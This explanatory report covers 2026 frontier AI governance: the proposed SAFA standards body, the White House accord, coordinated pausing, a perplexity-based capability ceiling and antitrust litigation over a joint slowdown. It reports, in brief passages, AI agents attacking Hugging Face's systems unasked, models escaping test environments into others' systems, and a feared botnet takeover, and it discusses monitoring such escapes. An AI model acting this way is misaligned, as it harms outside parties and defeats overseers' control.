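Hassabis argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, was probably only a few years away. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he warned that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

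His plan had two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous hacking and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The executive order of June had already created a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, so the first stage would mostly have moved the testing to a new organisation. The second stage would have gone further by giving an outside tester the power to refuse a release.

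Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. Industry would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thought necessary to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The body would also decide which models count as frontier, using benchmarks it updated regularly. Besides submitting to tests, developers of such models would be expected to publish descriptions of them, strengthen their own security, pay for safety research and help fix vulnerabilities after release, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

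*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, who generally opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The events of June help explain this support. Anthropic had negotiated the return of its models with no established procedure to follow, and AI companies have good reason to want written rules if they can lose their best product overnight.

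The three chief executives disagreed, however, about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred a US-led international forum, like the UN's nuclear watchdog, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

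### From a White House order to a private plan

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would have supervised the new body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government did anything more.

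OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a standards body. Nine days later The Information reported that they meant to launch it on their own, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. People familiar with the plan described four functions:

- **Testing before release.** SAFA would support tests by third parties and set the benchmarks that decide which models need them.
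- **Incident reporting.** It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and a common deadline would at least have shown whether that was too long.
- **Certifying auditors.** It would set qualifications for the firms and people who audit developers. At present, each developer decides for itself who is competent.
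- **Existing promises.** It would spell out what developers must do to keep the safety commitments they have already made.

The first function could be the most useful for release decisions, because a common test would give developers comparable results for each other's models. But the working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough resources for testing and wanted SAFA to run its own tests too, which raised the question of how the two would divide the work.

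The group was also discussing possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. Her experience would be useful, but a body that certifies auditors would have to keep her out of decisions about METR.

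SAFA was still a plan in early December. The detailed accounts all date from September, and the companies have announced neither a launch nor a chief executive since then. Its membership rules and enforcement powers remain unsettled.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis and the working group both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Much of its power comes from federal law, although it is called self-regulatory. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA inspects those firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities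 and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its penalties.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | No legal duty; membership rules undecided |
| Examinations | Regular inspections of member firms | Tests up to 30 days before release | Undecided whether SAFA would test models itself |
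| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release without a pass, in the second stage | None announced |
| Government supervision | SEC | US government | None planned |

SAFA would therefore lack compulsory membership and government supervision, and possibly examinations and penalties. The earlier example of two developers, in which each gained 2 by rushing whatever the other did, shows the effect of penalties. Suppose a standards body imposed a fine of 3 on any developer that rushed. Rushing would then be worth 9 if the rival tested and 3 if the rival rushed. Testing would still be worth 10 and 4, so each developer should test even if it did not trust the other. Any fine above 2 has this effect if the body catches every offender. If it catches only half of them, the fine must be above 4.

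A voluntary body may be unable to impose a fine that large, because a member can resign instead of paying. If SAFA membership is worth 1 to a developer in reputation or sales, the developer will pay at most 1, so it still gains by rushing. A broker would have to give up most of its business to escape a FINRA fine this way. SAFA would need something that made its membership nearly as valuable as FINRA's, such as large customers who refused to buy uncertified models.

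FINRA's record also shows that legal powers are not enough if a regulator rarely uses them. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which is not neutral because it advises firms that litigate over securities, identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

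Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see a problem with companies paying their own evaluators. The closest precedent is the credit-rating business, where bond issuers paid for their own ratings, and that arrangement destroyed public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect itself by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because those members' interests can shift over time. They would have neutral funders pay for writing the definition of a safe model, developers pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations.

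Brokers' accounts are also easier to examine than AI models. An examiner can check whether a firm has enough capital, but a model's score depends on the tools and effort the testers put in, as the o1 tests showed. The model may change after the tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuing to monitor its models, and warn that early verdicts will be provisional. They also say that an organisation with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

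### The accord of September 29

While the three companies worked on SAFA, Zuckerberg was drafting an alternative. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner in late September. Zuckerberg circulated his draft, Huang gathered support, and on September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

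Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. The signatories thus included xAI but not two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. No Chinese developer signed, nor did smaller Western ones such as Cohere.

The signers made four commitments, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

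1. Run internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and that stop models from breaking into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
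4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted that the accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.

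That second gap matters because the auditors are to assess a company's controls, not whether its model is safe to release. Suppose one company requires its monitors to catch 60% of a model's attempts to leave a test environment, and they catch 65%. Another requires 99%, and its monitors catch 97%. An auditor who compares each company with its own rule would pass the first and fail the second, even though the second has stronger controls. SAFA's common standards could correct this if both companies accepted them.

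A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now follows the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on the first dates, which Stan set out.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
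| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company thus has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies commit only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies could meet every deadline without delaying any release for an audit.

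AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that the leading developers already had everything the accord requires. They did have safety teams and outside evaluators, but they had not necessarily given an outsider the job the accord describes. For example, none of the four evaluators that OpenAI took on in November is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A serious auditor would fill that gap at OpenAI, but a company could also meet the deadline by relabelling an existing evaluator without changing anything in practice.

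### Who should write the rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that someone has to go first. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, the White House had asked them to agree among themselves, and the companies have much of the expertise in testing frontier models. They also have a fairly good answer to the collective action problem. If three of the leading developers accept the same tests, none of them falls behind the other two by testing carefully, and an agreement among three is easier to reach and check than one among thirty.

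The agreement would still not cover their other competitors. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn, and no private American body can make Moonshot wait 30 days. Hassabis's second stage would have required foreign models to pass as well in the US market, but the three companies lost that part when they gave up on government backing.

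Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no central body, public or private, governing the industry. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports this position along with Huang's view that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve. There is a sensible case for Meta's position. A developer knows its model best and is the only one that can fix it. If every company relied on SAFA's test, they would all miss whatever it missed. Meta would also have to follow rules that three of its competitors had written. The draft order had made no progress in two months, but Zuckerberg's approach produced a signed accord within days, which all three of SAFA's planners accepted. He told reporters that the accord was "a start".

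But recent events count against relying on each company's own controls. By September Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta itself had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments or into other people's systems. Some of the organisations harmed were not customers of the company responsible, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Individual responsibility does not slow the race between companies either, because a company can take full responsibility for its own model and still put pressure on a more careful rival by releasing early. Outside audits are the accord's best remedy for the weaknesses in companies' own controls, but it has no remedy for the pressure to release early.

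Smaller developers object to the cost of common rules and to who writes them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails and said that the dispute was over who writes them. As for cost, if passing the tests took $20 million a year in staff and equipment, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a vice chair of the White House task force, has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

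Hassabis anticipated part of this. He would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and academics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. An exemption removes most of the burden, but someone still has to decide where the frontier begins and how quickly to move that threshold. A start-up would face the full requirements just as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. That timing is right if the requirements match the danger a model poses, but otherwise it benefits the leaders.

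Open-weight developers have a further reason to worry, because a standard that required continuous monitoring or the ability to withdraw a model would rule out open weights altogether. The joint deployment principles of 2022, which Cohere helped write, already leaned toward such requirements. Safety can justify a stricter test for open weights, but it does not justify excluding the people who know how such models are used from writing it.

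SAFA does worse on this point than Hassabis's proposal, which offered the open-source community seats on the board. Under the September plan, Meta and many open-source developers would be outside the first round of evaluations but might have to follow SAFA's standards later, if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that such developers would find it hard to take part in writing the standards, 李 reported. They could then be bound by rules that other companies had written without them. The charge of entrenchment cannot be proved or dismissed until SAFA publishes its rules. The relevant details are who votes on the threshold, whether it measures dangerous abilities or merely size, and who pays for testing a small company's model.

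Other critics think no private arrangement will be enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory, with independent audits. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called self-regulation "not viable" because conflicts of interest are inevitable. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new institutions without solving the problem. That suspicion is reasonable, since the Forum is three years old and still has no power over its members.

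FINRA's example supports these critics, since its members cannot simply leave. The main argument against them is practical, because the Trump administration does not want a licensing system and its order on Fable 5 did little to strengthen the case for government power over releases. Laws could also come from other countries. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to open their combined markets only to developers that accept mandatory testing and independent audits. Such a group would not need Washington's agreement, but its members would have to stay united when a developer threatened to withhold its best model.

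### What could block a release

Neither arrangement can currently stop a company from releasing a model. SAFA could gain that power most directly through a law making its approval a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, as in Hassabis's second stage. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. That authority was written for securities, and extending it to AI models would probably take an act of Congress.

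Without a law, members could sign contracts promising not to release any model that failed SAFA's assessment. A court could enforce such a promise, but competitors who agree to keep each other's products off the market risk an antitrust case. Buyers could achieve something similar with less legal risk if governments, banks and cloud providers each decided to refuse uncertified models. A developer could still release such a model but would lose much of the income. Guaranteed access to models would matter under any of these arrangements. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit their money and their models together for several years, so that a company could not withdraw either after a bad result. The commitment would include models that developers use only internally.

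The accord could influence releases in fewer steps, because a company's board can already stop one. Each company could adopt a rule against releasing a frontier model while a serious finding from its auditor remains unresolved, unless the independent committee agrees in writing and publishes its reasons. This would require no new law or agreement between competitors. The committees are supposed to make sure that their companies fix the problems auditors find, but the published commitments give them no say over when a model is released.

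## The proposed joint slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit

A board committee can delay only its own company's models. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly backed a stronger measure, a joint slowdown. This directly addresses the collective action problem, because no leader loses ground by waiting if all of them wait. It is also the kind of cooperation that US antitrust law is least likely to permit. Four customers sued six days after the proposal appeared.

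### Pausing when a test fails

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab stopped. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust specialist Felstead (2026) thinks this was clearly because no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

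Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower scheme later that year, in *Coordinated Pausing*. A pause would start only when a test had found something dangerous, and would cover only related work. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
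4. Researchers analyse the dangerous ability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose one company finds that its model can coach a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The company stops work on the model and tells its rivals. Two of them are training similar models, and they stop too, although neither has seen the ability in its own model. Six weeks later, the first company traces the problem to some laboratory manuals in the training data, removes them and retrains the model, which then passes the test. The rivals check their own data and resume training. All three have lost about six weeks, so none has fallen behind the others.

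The scheme depends on the two rivals pausing even though their own models failed no test, and either could do better by quietly continuing. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make such companies keep to the pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, the developers sign an agreement. In the third, they all use the same auditor, who tests every model, and they agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

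By mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had written that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

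### The essays on pacing

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Amodei expressed a worry, rather than a calculated estimate, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

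Amodei favoured "pacing" over a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, so he argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. But a company under commercial pressure could spend the time on its next product instead.

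Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company hosts embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei combined the last step with support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and for stronger protection against model theft. He did not insist on the order, but the second step clearly needs the first, because companies have little reason to trust each other's promises to go slowly if nobody can check them.

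The American Conservative quoted, in order to attack it, a passage in which Amodei said regulation was the most effective way to pace development because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to begin setting standards together in the meantime, but he saw a legal obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that he thought officials could stay out of the companies' talks but would have to grant "a narrow waiver" for some discussions of safety.

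Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version is easier to carry out but does less for safety, because a company that withholds its best model can still use it to build the next one, and the model can still do harm inside the company's own systems.

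Others were hostile. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper had an obvious interest in criticizing the plan, but the problem it raised is real. A slowdown that excludes Chinese developers does not meet the Anthropic Institute's condition that labs in several countries stop together, and one designed to preserve an American lead gives those developers little reason to join.

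The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), relied much less on agreement between companies. It outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit the pace of development, partly to keep AI from building its successors entirely on its own. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

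Some people who want AI to slow down found this too mild. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, a 90-day wait at each step only delays the danger. But the turn to legislation did solve the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down on government orders have not conspired with each other.

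### A ceiling based on perplexity

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed another way to slow down, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

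A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of a word. To find its perplexity on a passage, a tester takes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, multiplies them together, and adjusts for length. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

If a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so an agreed limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that no lab could go below without proof of its safeguards.

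Measuring perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number that a tester can work out quickly without a panel of experts. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

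Two models might both have a perplexity of 4. If one of them then went through months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, it could learn to finish jobs that would take an engineer a day. Its perplexity might hardly change, so the limit would treat the two models as equals. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its products by spending its computing power on this kind of training. METR is looking for misbehaviour at OpenAI in the same kind of training. A lab might also find the limit easy to game. It could leave the kind of text that the testers use out of its training data, and its model would then predict that text badly while remaining good at most other things.

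Kaplan's objections look right to the extent that ability now comes from training that perplexity doesn't track. They are reasons to replace perplexity as the measure, but they don't rule out having a limit. Tests on real tasks would be harder to game, but the labs would have to agree on which tasks to include and how hard the testers should try. They would also be agreeing on how good their products may be, which brings the proposal into conflict with antitrust law.

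### Why a joint delay is legally dangerous

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone's trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. In most cases they use the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se". Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court does not consider their reasons.

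A joint delay resembles a limit on output. If three oil refiners agree to leave their tankers in port for three months, no court will ask whether they meant well. Three AI companies that agree to withhold finished models for three months have made the same kind of agreement. Customers are left with older products, and no company faces pressure from the others' launches. Agreements to slow research can also cause legal trouble. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research arrangement to delay devices that reduce smog. The carmakers settled.

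Developers might find a more favorable precedent in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court observed that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright, but it applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot offer football unless they agree on some rules. It still struck down the television plan. A developer could argue that safe frontier AI also requires some agreement between competitors. The obvious objection is that all of them already sell models without such an agreement.

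A joint slowdown may be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court can consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but it cannot accept the argument that competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress has already settled that question.

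The parallel with AI is close but inexact. The engineers' ban was permanent and covered every project, whether or not anyone had found a danger, while a pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be temporary and would follow a failed test. Felstead thinks courts might judge such pauses more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry more immediately about years of litigation, whatever the outcome.

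The companies could owe large sums, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case receives three times the damage suffered. Suppose that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury finds that a three-month joint delay made the service worth 5% less to them. Each subscriber has lost $1 a month, or $3, so the total damage is $30 million and the companies would owe $90 million. A friendly administration could decline to sue them, but it could not stop customers or state attorneys general from doing so.

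Felstead applies this reasoning to the versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pauses raise little concern, because the companies have made no agreement. A signed agreement carries a serious risk of per se treatment. A shared auditor with separate contracts is easier to defend, but still troublesome, since one company's failed test would keep another company's product off the market. If a statute required the pause, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He also points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

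### Partial protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 gives companies some protection. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, which in the example would be $30 million instead of $90 million. But Congress wrote the act for companies that do research together, and a pause is an agreement to do less. The act also generally doesn't cover agreements on how the partners market their products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection partial and advises companies to involve the government.

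A 2014 statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, is more useful for sharing warnings. It assured companies that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Such information is usually technical and does not reveal a company's future prices, output or business plans to competitors. A description of a jailbreak fits that reasoning well, but news that a rival's unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking fits it less well, because it also reveals what the rival is about to sell.

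Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department replies in a business review letter. A favourable letter would be useful for a common test or a warning system, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and the department can change its mind.

Companies have less general guidance on collaboration than they used to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies published in 2000 and maintained until 2024. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI labs. Even the old guidelines would have fit a slowdown poorly, since the benefits of collaboration they described were making products cheaper, more valuable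 or quicker to reach the market.

European law has the same slant. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical or economic progress, pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. Safety arguments therefore have a clearer legal route than in the United States, but a pause would still have to meet all four conditions. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects and lists the "quicker launch" of new products among the benefits to consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for holding back technology by agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

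### Three acts, from safest to riskiest

How much two competitors risk depends mostly on which decisions each still makes alone.

| What A and B do | What each still decides alone | Likely treatment in the US | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends B the signature of a flaw, meaning the pattern by which B can recognise an attack that uses it | Whether to fix it, and everything about its own models | The agencies' 2014 statement covers much of this | Low |
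| A and B adopt the same safety test | Whether and when to release | Rule of reason | Moderate, depending on who writes and controls the test |
| A and B agree to hold back any model until it passes | Almost nothing about timing once a model fails | Possibly illegal per se | High |

The risk in the middle row is mainly that companies could use a test against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people linked to a maker of boiler parts used their positions in a standards body to suggest that a rival's product broke the safety code. The Supreme Court held the standards body liable. An AI test would raise the same suspicion if three companies wrote it and a fourth company's models always failed it. Open rules and outside experts on the committee would lower the risk.

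A single sentence in a contract can move an arrangement from the second row to the third. Without that sentence, A and B can each announce that they will not release a model that fails the test, and the result for the public may be the same. This is lawful if each decides independently. A court can more easily infer an agreement the more closely the announcements match and the sooner they follow a private meeting. A conditional promise such as "We will wait if they wait" is riskier than a plain one because it resembles the offer that led the FTC to take action against the printing company Valassis in 2006. Its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to offer a competitor a truce on prices, and the FTC acted although nobody had accepted.

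### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on September 18, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

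The plaintiffs' case consists almost entirely of public statements. They describe Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' same-day replies as the acceptance. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

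The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves that competition is too dangerous, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026), they also have no objection to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or exemptions. Their objection to competitors deciding this together is nearly the holding of *Professional Engineers*, and it is legally strong.

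The plaintiffs' facts are weaker. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to slow down, and none of the public statements they rely on specifies a speed, a date or a model. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior among competitors is not enough. Lehane's confirmation is their best evidence that the companies did more than compliment each other. But the work OpenAI confirmed that week concerned a plan for a standards body, later known as SAFA, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents showing that the talks went beyond it.

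Harm will also be hard to prove. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the essay, so a subscriber would have to show that ChatGPT would have been even better without the alleged pact. When OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models that autumn, each gave its own safety reasons. The request for a waiver is also ambiguous evidence, because a company that asks for permission may know that its plan is unlawful or may simply be trying to obey the law. If such requests counted as evidence of guilt, companies would stop making them, although the plaintiffs say they don't object to waiver requests.

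The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27. The judge refused to let it leave the joint case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The dispute was procedural, and the court had not yet decided whether the companies made an unlawful agreement.

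On November 12, a group of non-profits sued some of the same companies, asking a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The non-profits rely on the executives' own predictions of catastrophe. The customers in the antitrust suit also rely on statements by Amodei and his rivals, but they argue that the companies may not slow down together.

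### Who wants an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would cover certain conversations, but the request that reached Washington seems to have been larger. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would let the companies decide how fast the whole market moves, whereas a waiver for conversations would let safety researchers compare what they know about a danger.

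On behalf of OpenAI, Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting the work. He is probably right that shared standards and evaluators can go ahead without these, but an agreed delay probably can't. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than it seems if they have different activities in mind.

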